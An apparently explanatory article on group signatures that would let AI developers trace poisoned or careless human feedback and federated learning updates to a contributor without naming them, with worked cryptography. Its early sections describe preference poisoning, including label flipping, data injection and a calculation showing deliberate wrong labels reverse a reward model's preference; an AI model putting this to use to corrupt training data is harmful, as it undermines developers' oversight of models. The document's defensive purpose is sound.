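# Group signatures for anonymous but attributable training data and human feedback

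## Contributors, bad data and the question of attribution

A group signature is a digital signature that lets anyone verify that the signer is an enrolled member of a group, without revealing which one. Companies train AI models on judgements and data from thousands of people, some of whom are careless and a few of whom may want to damage the model. When a trained model misbehaves, its developer would like to find the data responsible and the person who supplied it. Many contributors would rather stay anonymous, for reasons unrelated to sabotage. If every contributor signed each item with a group signature, a developer might be able to link bad data to one contributor after discovering the harm, without ever learning who that contributor is.

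Contributors are either labellers (people who label or compare items) or clients (devices or organisations that take part in federated learning).

### How comparisons and updates train a model

Developers of chatbots collect much of their human feedback as comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses from a model, and marks the better one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method, RLHF for short, into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they have the language model produce responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. Labellers often grade how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, but in Anthropic's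 early work and elsewhere, developers kept only which response the labeller preferred when they trained the reward model.

The reward model assigns a number $r(x,y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers usually fit it with a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives in this form:

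$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for $y_1$ gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores affects the probability, so pairwise data cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

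Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) represents each comparison used in this method as $(s, a, a', o)$, where $s$ is the prompt, $a$ and $a'$ are the two responses, and $o$ is the choice, either $+1$ or $-1$. With or without a reward model, all the choices adjust the same parameters, so nobody can isolate one labeller's contribution by inspecting the finished model.

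Developers rarely deal with individual labellers. Lambert describes a market in which developers buy comparisons from vendors, who recruit the workers and deliver the data in weekly batches. A typical contract might run for six weeks, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. AI models now supply some of the feedback that people used to give, but the human workforce is still large. According to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors.

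Federated learning works differently, because the data never leave their owners. *AnoFel*, a 2025 design for anonymous federated learning by Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi, outlines the usual process. A server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns only an update, a long list of numbers that indicates how the parameters should change. The server combines the updates, sends out the new model and repeats the process until further rounds no longer improve the model. Individual updates still leak information about the data behind them, so many systems add secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. A client therefore signs something much coarser than a labeller does, because one update may condense all the records of a hospital.

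### Poisoned contributions and low-quality labels

A low-quality label is wrong through carelessness, lack of skill or automation. A poisoned contribution is a label, example or model update that someone makes to change the model's behaviour in a way the trainer does not want. One person can produce both. A contractor who has worked on models for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor was unsure how much difference it made, with hundreds of others also rating prompts.

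The Bradley-Terry formula shows roughly how much more harm deliberately wrong labels do than random ones. Suppose $y_1$ is the better response, and let $d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ be its current lead. In training, one comparison changes $d$ by an amount proportional to $1-\sigma(d)$ if the labeller chose $y_1$ and to $-\sigma(d)$ if the labeller chose $y_2$. These are the derivatives of the log-probability of the recorded choice. At $d = 2$, the derivative is 0.12 for a correct label, $-0.88$ for a deliberately wrong one and, on average, $-0.38$ for a coin toss. At $d = 0$, the coin toss has no average effect, but the deliberately wrong label still gives $-0.5$. Deliberately wrong answers can therefore reverse the reward model's preference, whereas random ones only weaken it. A saboteur can also limit the wrong answers to the subject they want to affect.

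Labels that a worker copies from a chatbot count as low-quality, because the worker wants to save time rather than steer the model. But the errors in these labels may not be random. Workers who use the same chatbot may well submit the same mistakes, which can look like deliberate coordination.

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways of poisoning preference data: label flipping, which reverses choices on existing comparisons, and data injection, which adds new comparisons. A labeller who just chooses between ready-made responses can only flip labels, but one who also writes the prompts can inject data.

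It is hard to know how much of this enrolled labellers do. The contractor's account to Cox is anonymous and includes no measurement of the effect. Organised poisoning does exist elsewhere. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a campaign that gives website owners links to faulty code, which they hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Signatures by enrolled contributors can't be used to trace this kind of poisoning, because crawlers copy web pages without anyone enrolling the owners first.

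### Why trainers want names and contributors want cover

Carelessness alone is enough reason for trainers to want attribution. Cox found that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their work for using AI to do it. Mercor, a vendor that employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it removes people as soon as it confirms such use. The instructions for reviewers who look for it forbid AI-detection tools as unreliable and direct reviewers to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." To judge a pattern, a reviewer has to know which items came from the same person. Vendors now learn this by monitoring identified workers. Futurism reports that Mercor's contractors have to install time-tracking software.

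Honest contributors can benefit from attribution too. *Dragoon*, a 2020 design by Lu, Tang and Wang for paying crowd workers through a blockchain, describes how some workers, or bots posing as workers, submit junk to collect the fee, while some requesters reject good answers to keep the data without paying. Requesters usually guard against junk by mixing in test questions with known answers. A worker who can prove which answers were theirs has at least some evidence against an unfair rejection.

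But contributors also have several reasons to stay anonymous. One is the nature of the material. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports on Kenyan workers whose labour lies behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots, and someone might understandably not want a permanent record linking their name to a week of such work. Workers may also fear retaliation. According to Futurism, many of the American data workers whom the reporter Karen Hao interviewed for a short documentary asked for anonymity for this reason. The contractors who spoke to Cox were not permitted to talk to the press. However, these people feared the consequences of describing their jobs, and a signature scheme for labels would not have protected them from that. Their cases are good evidence that data workers distrust the firms that hire them, but only indirect evidence that they want their individual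 comparisons to be anonymous.

The argument is stronger in federated learning, where the fact that someone took part can itself be sensitive. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi point to research that uses fitness trackers to follow the sleep of patients with neurocognitive disorders, or to study heart health in sexual minority adults. Anyone who learns that a particular person's tracker took part learns something about that person's health or sexuality without seeing any data. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because it conceals what each client sent but the server still knows who the clients are.

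### What an ordinary signature gives away

The standard tool for attribution is the digital signature, which consists of three algorithms. Key generation produces a secret key and a matching public key. Signing takes the secret key and a message and produces a signature. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature, and accepts or rejects. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key, and verification fails if anyone changes even one character of the message.

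A labeller would have to sign the prompt, both responses in their order, the choice, and a serial number as a single record. If the signature covered only the choice, anyone could move it to a different pair of responses. Without the serial number, a vendor could submit the same signed comparison twice and charge for both.

Verifying an ordinary digital signature requires the signer's own public key. A certificate normally links that key to a name, so that a trainer can tell an employee's key from a stranger's. Removing the name only partly protects the labeller, because the same key still verifies everything they have signed. A trainer can use it to collect the labeller's entire history, and a single leak from payroll would then link all of it to a name.

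### Anonymity, pseudonymity and unlinkability

Several terms describe the privacy that an ordinary signature destroys, and they are easy to confuse. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) gives the standard definitions. Each is stated from the viewpoint of an "attacker", meaning anyone trying to find out the protected information, even lawfully or with good intentions.

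- Anonymity: the attacker cannot sufficiently identify a person within a set of people, the anonymity set.
- Pseudonymity: the person uses an identifier other than a real name.
- Unlinkability: the attacker cannot sufficiently tell whether two items, such as two messages, are related.

Suppose Ruth, one of 1,000 labellers at a vendor, compares 40 pairs of responses on Tuesday. If her comparisons reach the trainer marked "labeller 417", she is pseudonymous. The trainer does not know her name, but can see that 417 began at eight, stopped for an hour at noon, and was unusually strict about medical advice. The trainer can add what she does on Wednesday to the same record. If each comparison instead arrives with only a proof that one of the 1,000 labellers made it, the comparisons are unlinkable as well as anonymous. On Pfitzmann and Hansen's account, this means the trainer still puts the chance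 that any two comparisons came from the same labeller at close to one in 1,000.

Ruth might also choose something in between, such as a new number for each project or each morning. Pfitzmann and Hansen order pseudonyms by how widely the holder uses them, from one used everywhere to one used for a single transaction. Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues (2013), in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, give the rule of thumb that a pseudonym protects better when its holder uses it less often, in fewer contexts, and with less personal data attached.

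All of this depends on who is looking. Ruth was never anonymous on that Tuesday to the vendor that pays her. Much of the terminology also assumes, as Pfitzmann and Hansen state, that the attacker learns nothing about the sender from the content of the message. A bare choice between two responses comes fairly close to meeting that assumption, but a written comment on why one response is better may not.

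Because the signatures are unlinkable, a trainer who finds one bad comparison from Tuesday has no way to find the other 39 from the same contributor.

### A running example and five conditions

Suppose 1,000 labellers sign 200 comparisons each, for a total of 200,000. Ten of the labellers are saboteurs who each poison 100 comparisons and do the other 100 honestly, so 1,000 comparisons, or 0.5% of the dataset, are poisoned.

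A wrong label in this dataset is weak evidence that the labeller acted maliciously. Assuming labellers get 5% of their sincere comparisons wrong, the 199,000 sincere comparisons contain 9,950 honest mistakes, and only about one in eleven wrong labels is poisoned.

For anonymous attribution to work here, five things have to happen.

1. The contributor signs the item. Otherwise the trainer cannot rule out that an outsider slipped the comparison in, or that someone altered it on the way.
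2. The trainer traces the harm to the item. A saboteur's signature is as valid as anyone else's, so something other than the signature has to lead from a misbehaving model back to particular records among the 200,000.
3. Someone links the item to the contributor's other items. A comparison drawn at random has a 0.5% chance of being poisoned. Among the other 199 comparisons by the author of a known poisoned one, 99 are poisoned, which is almost half. Without linking, the trainer removes one bad comparison and leaves 999.
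4. The name stays hidden. It must stay hidden from the trainer at the very least, and throughout the investigation as well as before it.
5. A consequence follows. The trainer discards the contributor's data, say, or refuses further work from the same source.

Linking a contributor's submissions weakens their anonymity. The 200 comparisons that expose a saboteur's habit would expose an honest labeller's habits just as well, and the trainer cannot tell which kind of labeller made the comparisons until it has linked them. Pfitzmann and Hansen treat pseudonymity as the whole range between anonymity and accountability, including both extremes, so a design has to choose a point in that range and decide who may move a contributor along it.

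Mercor can remove a contractor because it knows who the contractor is. A trainer without names has to revoke the contributor's credential instead, meaning the secret value and certificate with which an enrolled contributor signs. Revocation punishes a saboteur only if they cannot enrol again and receive a new credential.

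## What a group signature proves and what opening it reveals

Each labeller needs their own credential. If all 1,000 signed with one shared key, their signatures would reveal nothing about which of them had signed, but anyone who got a copy of the key could sign as a labeller, and nobody could work out who had leaked it. Lehmann's lecture *Group Signatures* starts from this failed design. In 1991, David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced a better one, the group signature, in which each member has a different secret key and a single public key verifies all members' signatures. A group manager holds another secret key and uses it to identify who made a signature.

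### The algorithms of a modern scheme

Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, in *Foundations of Group Signatures*, gave formal definitions in 2003 for a group whose members never change. That would not suit a vendor who takes on new labellers every week. Bellare, Shi and Zhang (2004), in *Foundations of Group Signatures*, a sequel with the same main title, covered groups that people can join at any time. Their model divides the manager's job between an issuer, who enrols members, and an opener, who can identify signers. Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues, in *On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures*, restate its algorithms:

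1. Setup produces the group public key, the issuer's secret key and the opener's secret key.
2. User key generation gives a future member a personal key pair.
3. Join and issue are the two halves of a conversation between the new member and the issuer. The member comes away with a signing key, and the issuer adds an entry to a register.
4. Sign takes the signing key and a message and produces a signature.
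5. Verify takes the group public key, the message and the signature, and accepts or rejects.
6. Open takes the opener's key, the register, the message and the signature. It returns a member and a proof that this member signed, or 0 if it cannot identify anyone.
7. Judge takes the accused member's personal public key and the opener's proof, and accepts or rejects the accusation.

The judge algorithm guards against a dishonest opener. Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi point out that such an opener could ignore the key and accuse an arbitrary member, or falsely claim that a signature can't be opened. In the running example, the vendor could be the issuer, the trainer would verify signatures, and a third party could hold the opener's key.

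### Security as three games

Cryptographers define security through games between an attacker and a referee. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can win more than negligibly more often than by luck. The definition must specify exactly which keys the attacker holds.

| Game | Keys the attacker may hold | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | The issuer's key and every member's signing key | Tells which of two members made a signature |
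| Traceability | The opener's key and the signing keys of dishonest members | Makes a valid signature that an honest opener cannot attribute, or cannot prove to the judge |
| Non-frameability | The issuer's key, the opener's key and the signing keys of all members but the victim | Makes a signature and an accepted proof that name the victim, who never signed that message |

In the anonymity game, the attacker picks a message and two members, say Ruth and Samuel. The referee tosses a coin $b$ to choose one of them and returns that member's signature on the message. The attacker may ask the opener to open any other signature before making a guess $b'$ at the value of $b$. The scheme is anonymous if $\left|\Pr[b'=b]-\tfrac12\right|$ is negligible for every feasible attacker.

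This anonymity also makes signatures unlinkable. Suppose the attacker had a test that detects when two signatures share a signer. Holding Ruth's key, the attacker could sign a second message as Ruth and test that signature against the referee's. A match would mean that Ruth had made the referee's signature. Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi tried several formal versions of unlinkability and could derive each from anonymity.

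The attacker in the traceability game does not get the issuer's key, because with it the attacker could certify invented members and sign in their names. A trainer can therefore rely on traceability only to the extent that the vendor enrols real people. Non-frameability, however, protects Ruth even if the vendor and the opener conspire against her.

Direct anonymous attestation is a relative of group signatures that has no opener. A computer's security chip uses it to sign statements about the machine. Manufacturers had sold more than 500 million of these chips when Lehmann gave the lecture. Lehmann said that all the security models and schemes for direct anonymous attestation had problems, and that signatures in the version standardised by ISO were trivial to forge.

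### A certificate on a secret number

Most practical schemes follow a pattern that Lehmann calls "Sign & Encrypt & Prove". The member chooses a secret number and the issuer signs it, and this signature is the member's certificate. To sign a message, the member encrypts an identifying value under the opener's key and proves that the value belongs to somebody with a certificate. The scheme below combines published parts in this way, much as *Group Signatures with Selective Linkability* (Garms and Lehmann) does.

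The arithmetic takes place in a group, here a set of points on an elliptic curve whose size is a large prime $p$. Given an element $g$ and a number $u$, a computer calculates $g^u$ quickly, but nobody knows a feasible way to get $u$ back from $g^u$. Multiplying $g^u$ by $g^v$ gives $g^{u+v}$, so anyone can add two hidden numbers. Multiplying them takes a pairing, a function that maps one element from each of two groups to an element of a third:

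$$\mathrm{pair}(P^a, Q^b) = \mathrm{pair}(P,Q)^{ab}$$

Anyone can use a pairing to check that one hidden number is the product of two others, without learning any of them.

The issuer chooses a secret $x$ and publishes $X = g_2^x$. The elements $g$, $g_1$, $h_1$ and $g_2$ are public. To join, Ruth picks a secret $u$ and computes

$$M = g_1 h_1^{u}, \qquad Y = g^{u}.$$

She sends both to the issuer, with a proof that they contain the same $u$. The issuer checks who she is, writes $Y$ next to her name in the register, picks a random number $e$ and returns the pair $(A, e)$, where

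$$A = M^{1/(x+e)}.$$

This is a BBS certificate, named after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham. Ruth can check it with the public values, because a correct $A$ satisfies $\mathrm{pair}(A, X g_2^{e}) = \mathrm{pair}(M, g_2)$. On the left, the exponents $1/(x+e)$ and $x+e$ cancel. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026), a design for anonymous federated learning, uses the same certificate with two secret numbers in $M$ instead of one.

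The issuer never learns $u$. In the basic scheme of *Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004), the issuer generated every member's complete key and could have signed as anyone, so the paper also sketches a joining protocol in which the member contributes a secret. According to an early draft for the IETF, an internet standards body, the secret also stops a thief from using a certificate stolen from the issuer's logs. *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026), which specifies this way of issuing certificates, is still a draft.

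For almost twenty years, no one had a correct proof that outsiders cannot forge BBS certificates, until Tessaro and Zhu gave one in *Revisiting BBS Signatures* in 2023. Their proof relies on the strong Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is roughly that nobody can compute a fresh pair of the form $(g_1^{1/(x+e)}, e)$ without knowing $x$, even when given group elements with some powers of $x$ in the exponent. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of certificates issued. With 1,000 labellers, the loss is about ten bits of security, which is acceptable for a scheme designed for 128 bits.

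### Showing the certificate without revealing it

Ruth cannot simply attach $(A,e)$ to her labels, because the same pair on every label would act as a pseudonym. Instead, she disguises it afresh each time. She picks random numbers $a$ and $b$ and publishes three elements:

$$D = M^{b}, \qquad \bar A = A^{ab}, \qquad \bar B = D^{a}\bar A^{-e}$$

The trainer checks that $\mathrm{pair}(\bar A, X) = \mathrm{pair}(\bar B, g_2)$, which holds when $\bar B = \bar A^{x}$. A real certificate passes because $A^{x+e} = M$ gives $A^x = MA^{-e}$, and raising both sides to the power $ab$ gives $\bar A^x = \bar B$. For every other member, some choice of $a$ and $b$ would have produced the same three elements, so these elements don't reveal who signed, even to an issuer with a copy of every certificate.

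Passing this check proves little by itself, because an outsider could copy $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ from one of Ruth's signatures, raise both to the same power and pass as well. Ruth therefore has to prove that she knows the numbers behind the elements. She does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

The simplest case is a proof that Ruth knows the $u$ in $Y = g^u$. She picks a random number $k$ and sends $T = g^k$. The verifier replies with a random challenge $c$. Ruth answers with $s = k + cu$, and the verifier checks that $g^s = T\,Y^c$. In a small example, $g = 2$ and all multiplication is modulo 23. The powers of 2 then repeat after eleven steps, so exponents count modulo 11. If Ruth's secret is $u = 5$, then $Y = 2^5 = 32 = 9$. With $k = 6$, she sends $T = 18$. If the challenge is $c = 4$, her answer is $s = 6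 + 20 = 26 = 4$. The verifier accepts because $2^4 = 16$ and $18 \times 9^4 = 16$.

Anyone who can answer two different challenges for the same $T$ can subtract one answer from the other and calculate $u$, so only someone who knows $u$ can expect to pass. The exchange doesn't reveal $u$, because anyone can produce a convincing record of it without knowing $u$, by choosing $c = 4$ and $s = 4$ first and then calculating the $T$ that fits. This doesn't work in a real exchange, because Ruth has to send $T$ before she sees $c$.

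People must be able to check a signature without interacting with the signer, so Ruth computes the challenge herself as a hash of $T$ and the message. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes unpredictably with any change to the data. Ruth therefore cannot choose the challenge in advance, and the proof is valid only for that message. The security proofs treat the hash as a perfectly random function, as do those of most practical schemes, although this is an idealisation.

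Tessaro and Zhu originally proposed a shorter way to show a certificate, without $D$. During work on the draft standard, it emerged that this version depends on a less common assumption when the holder keeps some of the signed values secret, as Ruth does with $u$. The version with $D$ avoids that assumption but adds one group element and one number to the proof.

### One label from signing to opening

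On Tuesday, Ruth compares two responses and prefers the first. Her software writes this down as a record $m$. The opener has a secret key $z$ and a public key $Z = g^z$. The software picks a random number $t$ and encrypts Ruth's registered value $Y$ with a standard method, ElGamal encryption:

$$C_1 = g^{t}, \qquad C_2 = Y Z^{t}$$

Next it disguises the certificate, and finally it proves that Ruth knows numbers $e$, $a$, $1/b$, $u$ and $t$ for which all of these equations hold:

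$$\bar B = D^{a}\bar A^{-e}, \qquad g_1 = D^{1/b} h_1^{-u}, \qquad C_1 = g^{t}, \qquad C_2 = g^{u} Z^{t}$$

The proof ties the certificate to the encrypted value by using the same number $u$ in two equations. In the equation for $g_1$, $u$ is the secret in the certificate, and in the equation for $C_2$, it determines the encrypted value. If Ruth encrypted Samuel's value instead of her own, she could not satisfy both equations with the same $u$.

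The software hashes $m$ with all the public elements to get the challenge. The signature contains the five elements $\bar A$, $\bar B$, $D$, $C_1$ and $C_2$, the challenge, and five answers. On BLS12-381, a widely used curve, each signature takes up about 430 bytes, so the signatures for all 200,000 comparisons take up about 86 megabytes. In a prototype by Mishra and colleagues, a somewhat larger signature took 2.11 milliseconds to create and 3.01 milliseconds to verify, so a trainer could verify the whole dataset in about ten minutes on similar hardware.

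By verifying Ruth's signature, the trainer learns that someone with an enrolled member's key signed exactly this record. The signature does not show that the label is right, or that Ruth chose it herself rather than asking a chatbot. It also does not show whether the next label in the file comes from her or somebody else.

Months later, the trainer suspects the record and sends it to the opener. The opener verifies the signature and then decrypts:

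$$\frac{C_2}{C_1^{\,z}} = \frac{Y g^{zt}}{g^{tz}} = Y$$

For a small example, let $z = 3$, so $Z = 8$. If Ruth's software picked $t = 4$, the signature contains $C_1 = 16$ and $C_2 = 18$. The opener computes $16^3 = 2$ and $18/2 = 9$, which is Ruth's $Y$. For her next label, the software might pick $t = 7$ and produce the pair $13$ and $16$, which looks unrelated to the first but also decrypts to $9$. The opener looks up $9$ in the register and finds Ruth's name beside it.

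To convince a judge, the opener proves in zero knowledge that the same $z$ satisfies both $Z = g^z$ and $C_2/Y = C_1^z$. This assures the judge that the ciphertext contains $Y$ without revealing the opener's key. But the judge algorithm does not check that $Y$ belongs to Ruth. Something outside the scheme has to establish that, such as a register entry she signed under her own name when she joined.

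The three guarantees depend on different parts of the construction. To produce an untraceable signature, an attacker would have to forge a certificate or prove a false statement. To frame Ruth, an attacker would have to calculate her $u$ from $Y$. Her anonymity depends on the encryption, because the rest of the signature contains no information about her.

How strong the encryption has to be depends on how often the opener uses the key. Boneh and colleagues proved anonymity only against attackers who never see the result of an opening, and considered this reasonable because operators would control access to opening carefully. But if a trainer sends suspicious labels to the opener every week, a saboteur might submit altered copies of Ruth's signatures in the hope that the opener will reveal who made them. Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi found that anonymity against an attacker who sees the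 results of openings requires encryption that stays secure even if the attacker can have other ciphertexts decrypted. Plain ElGamal does not achieve this on its own, because anyone can turn one ciphertext into another with the same content. A deployed scheme would need a stronger form of encryption, or a proof that also rules out such alterations.

Sakai and colleagues found a gap in the definitions. Non-frameability prevents others from blaming Ruth for a signature she did not make, but it does not prevent a dishonest member from claiming one she did make. In one efficient scheme, by Groth, a member could forge a proof that they had signed somebody else's message. A labeller could use this to collect a bonus for Ruth's work. A saboteur could also pay or threaten a colleague to take the blame, which Sakai and colleagues call "proxy confession". They therefore add a requirement, opening soundness,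 that nobody can prove two different openings of one signature. The scheme above should meet it as long as no two members register the same $Y$, because an ElGamal ciphertext decrypts to exactly one value.

Ruth may want to prove that a label is hers, for instance to contest an unfair rejection. She can't do this with her signing key alone, because anonymity has to hold even against someone who has that key. But if her software kept $t$, she can reveal it, and anyone can then compute $C_2/Z^t = Y$.

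### What the signed message has to contain

Non-frameability protects Ruth only from being named as the signer of messages she never signed. If someone could move her signed choice to another pair of responses, the opener would attribute to her, with a valid proof, a choice she never made. So a group signature has to cover everything an ordinary signature would, along with the task and the time.

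- A hash of the prompt and both responses, in the order in which Ruth saw them. Because it is only a hash, the opener can verify the signature without reading the conversation.
- The label. Without it, someone at the vendor could change "first" to "second" and leave her signature in place.
- The task, including the version of the instructions. One project may ask which response is more helpful and another which is more dangerous. An honest answer to the second question would look like sabotage if someone moved it to the first.
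- The time window in which she gave the label. Otherwise, old labels could reappear in a later batch as new work.
- A serial number that the trainer assigns to each judgement it orders, so that it accepts only one signature for each.

Serial numbers matter more with group signatures than with ordinary ones. The trainer can spot an exact copy of a signed record submitted by a vendor, but Ruth can sign the same record ten times and produce ten signatures that look unrelated, because the software picks new random numbers each time. Serial numbers do not help if the trainer wants ten people's opinions on one comparison, since Ruth could fill all ten places. For that, the trainer would need a way to detect two signatures by one member on the same item, which is a limited form of linking.

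A signed record can carry a false time. A labeller who enrolled on Thursday could sign a record dated Tuesday, and a vendor who delivers weekly batches could include it. Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi observe that new members can backdate documents to before they joined, and suggest signing keys that change at the end of each period, so that a new member receives only the current key and cannot calculate earlier ones. A simpler precaution is for the trainer to collect signatures within each window and refuse late ones.

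When labellers leave the group, a scheme can either keep accepting the signatures they made as members or accept only signatures from people who are still members at verification. For training data, checking membership at the time of signing makes more sense, because a label from March may still be in the dataset in June, after its author has left. Checking current membership would also weaken anonymity, because anyone could verify an old signature against the group's successive public keys and find out when its author joined and left.

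In federated learning, the signed context must also identify the model, because an update replayed in a later round would push a different model in an outdated direction. In the design by Mishra and colleagues, the context is a hash of the accountability policy, the issuer's key, the validation settings, the round number, a digest of the current model and the time window. The draft BBS standard has a place for such information, called the presentation header in slides from the Internet Research Task Force. The slides give a date or a one-time random number as examples.

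If software simply joined the fields together, task "safety1" with item "23" and task "safety" with item "123" would both become "safety123", and one signature would cover both. Mishra and colleagues prevent this by fixing the order of the fields and recording the length of each.

Adding context also gives more clues about the signer. Lehmann warns that group signatures cannot protect privacy if the messages themselves identify people. A time stamp precise to the second might identify the only labeller working at four in the morning, whereas a one-day window would cover many people. For the same reason, the record should not include the labeller's device or location.

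### Signatures without an opener

Ring signatures, which Rivest, Shamir and Tauman introduced in 2001, have no issuer or opener. The signer collects the public keys of any set of people, adds their own, and produces a signature that any one of them could have made. The others don't have to agree to this or even know about it. The inventors' example was a leak from "a high-ranking White House official", where readers should be able to trust that the source holds such a post, but nobody should ever be able to find out who it is.

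A trainer could ask labellers to use the 1,000 enrolled keys as the ring. Each signature would then prove membership, and there would be no opener whom a court could order to reveal the author or whose key could be stolen. In the original scheme, the signature grows with the size of the ring. Even at 32 bytes per member, 200,000 signatures would take up 6.4 gigabytes, although later schemes are much more compact. The greater problem for attribution is that the trainer could not trace a poisoned label to its author. The trainer could discard the label, but could not find the saboteur's other 99 labels or refuse further work from the same person. Some ring signatures give up some unlinkability so that signatures by the same person can be linked.

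### What plain opening achieves

With a group signature, the opener can find the other 99. Opening one signature identifies who wrote that record only, so to find the same person's other records, the opener has to open the remaining 199,999 signatures and pick out those that contain the same $Y$. This is practical because each signature takes one short calculation. But the opener then knows who wrote every comparison in the dataset, including those of the 990 labellers who did nothing wrong. Garms and Lehmann reject opening as a method of linking for this reason, since every request to link records reveals the signer's full identity.

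The vendor can dismiss the saboteur by name, and the trainer can discard all 200 of the saboteur's comparisons. If the trainer has another way to trace the harm to a first poisoned label, which no signature scheme provides, plain opening meets all five conditions except the fourth. It fails that one because it attributes the label by revealing the contributor's name.

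## Linking contributions without naming the contributor

To find a saboteur's other labels, a trainer only needs to know which labels share an author. Finding this out through plain opening requires naming the author of every label in the dataset. Cryptographers have designed several ways to link labels without naming their authors. The designs differ in who can link labels and in whether someone has to decide to allow linking before the labels are created.

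### Linking and opening

Linking takes two signatures and returns "yes" if the same member made both and "no" otherwise, whereas opening takes one signature and returns the signer's name. Anyone who can open signatures can also link them by comparing the names, so the hard part is building a key that can be used only for linking.

*Short group signatures with controllable linkability* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2011) proposed such a linking key. Its definition requires that the key not help its holder open a signature or get the judge algorithm to accept a claim that a particular person signed. Linking and opening must also agree. Dishonest members should not be able to make two signatures that open to the same person but don't link, or that link but open to different people, even if they collude with the linker and the opener.

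If label A links to label B, and B links to C, then A and C also have the same author. Someone who can check enough pairs of labels for links can therefore sort a dataset by contributor, and a set of labels is easier to put a name to than a single label. According to *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026), opening one signature in a linkable scheme effectively reveals who made all the signatures linked to it. Similarly, if Ruth claims one label to contest a rejection, she also identifies herself as the author of every label linked to it.

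### A linking authority that compares signatures

In the scheme from the last section, Ruth's signature contains the pair $C_1 = g^t$ and $C_2 = YZ^t$, which encrypts her registered value $Y$ under the opener's key. Slamanig, Spreitzer and Unterluggauer, in *Adding Controllable Linkability to Pairing-Based Group Signatures For Free* (2014), showed that a linker can work with this pair as it stands. The opener, whose secret key is $z$, picks a random element $R$ from the second of the pairing's groups and gives the linker $R$ and $S = R^z$. The linker then computes

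$$\frac{\mathrm{pair}(C_2, R)}{\mathrm{pair}(C_1, S)} = \frac{\mathrm{pair}(Y,R)\cdot \mathrm{pair}(g,R)^{zt}}{\mathrm{pair}(g,R)^{tz}} = \mathrm{pair}(Y,R).$$

The random number $t$ cancels, so the result is the same for every signature Ruth makes. This result is a handle, a value that all of one contributor's linked signatures share but that does not name the contributor. To recover $Y$ from the handle, the linker would have to invert the pairing, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that. The signatures stay the same size and members sign exactly as before, whereas Hwang and colleagues' own design needed a second ciphertext in each signature and a proof that it matched the certificate.

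However, the linker must not see the register. A linker with the list of registered values could compute $\mathrm{pair}(Y,R)$ for all 1,000 labellers and match each handle to a labeller. Slamanig and colleagues therefore assume that the linker does not know the encrypted values. They suggest that members could register their secret in a different form from the one they encrypt, and prove when they join that the two forms match. In the running example, the vendor keeps the register, so it should not hold the linking key.

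Nobody has to decide whether to link Ruth's labels at the time she signs them. The linker can compare her March labels in June. *Group signatures with controllable linkability for dynamic membership* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2013) describes a scheme in which signatures remain linkable even if the membership changes in the meantime.

Garms and Lehmann object that comparing pairs scales badly, because $n$ signatures make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Comparing every pair would take 499,500 queries for 1,000 suspect labels and about 20 billion for all 200,000 labels. Even if the linker answers only yes or no, the trainer can avoid most of these queries by comparing each label with just one label from every bundle found so far. If the 1,000 suspect labels come from ten saboteurs, this takes fewer than 10,000 queries. The linker can do better still by computing one handle per signature and sorting the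 1,000 results.

Their other objection is harder to answer. The linker sees the signed records and learns which ones came from the same contributor. It sees only hashes of the conversations, but it can read the labels, tasks and time windows. With the key, it can also group the whole dataset by contributor, even if no one has asked it to.

The trainer also has to trust the linker's answers. A false "yes" would add an honest labeller's work to a saboteur's bundle, and a false "no" would protect the saboteur. *Non-Interactive Plaintext (In-)Equality Proofs and Group Signatures with Verifiable Controllable Linkability* (Blazy, Derler and colleagues, 2016) presents a scheme in which the linker must prove both kinds of answer. This was hard because the linker doesn't know the encrypted values, the decryption key or the random numbers the signers used. *Linking-Based Revocation for Group Signatures*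 (Slamanig, Spreitzer and Unterluggauer, 2017) instead addresses the linker's concentrated power, by splitting the linking key among several authorities who have to cooperate.

### A trapdoor for one suspect

*Traceable Signatures* (Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung, 2004) describes a way to find one suspect's signatures without opening everybody's. The manager can release a trapdoor for a single member, a secret value with which anyone can test whether that member made a given signature. Assistants, called "clerks" in the paper, can scan signatures stored in different places at the same time. They can't use the trapdoor to sign as the suspect or to identify who made the other signatures.

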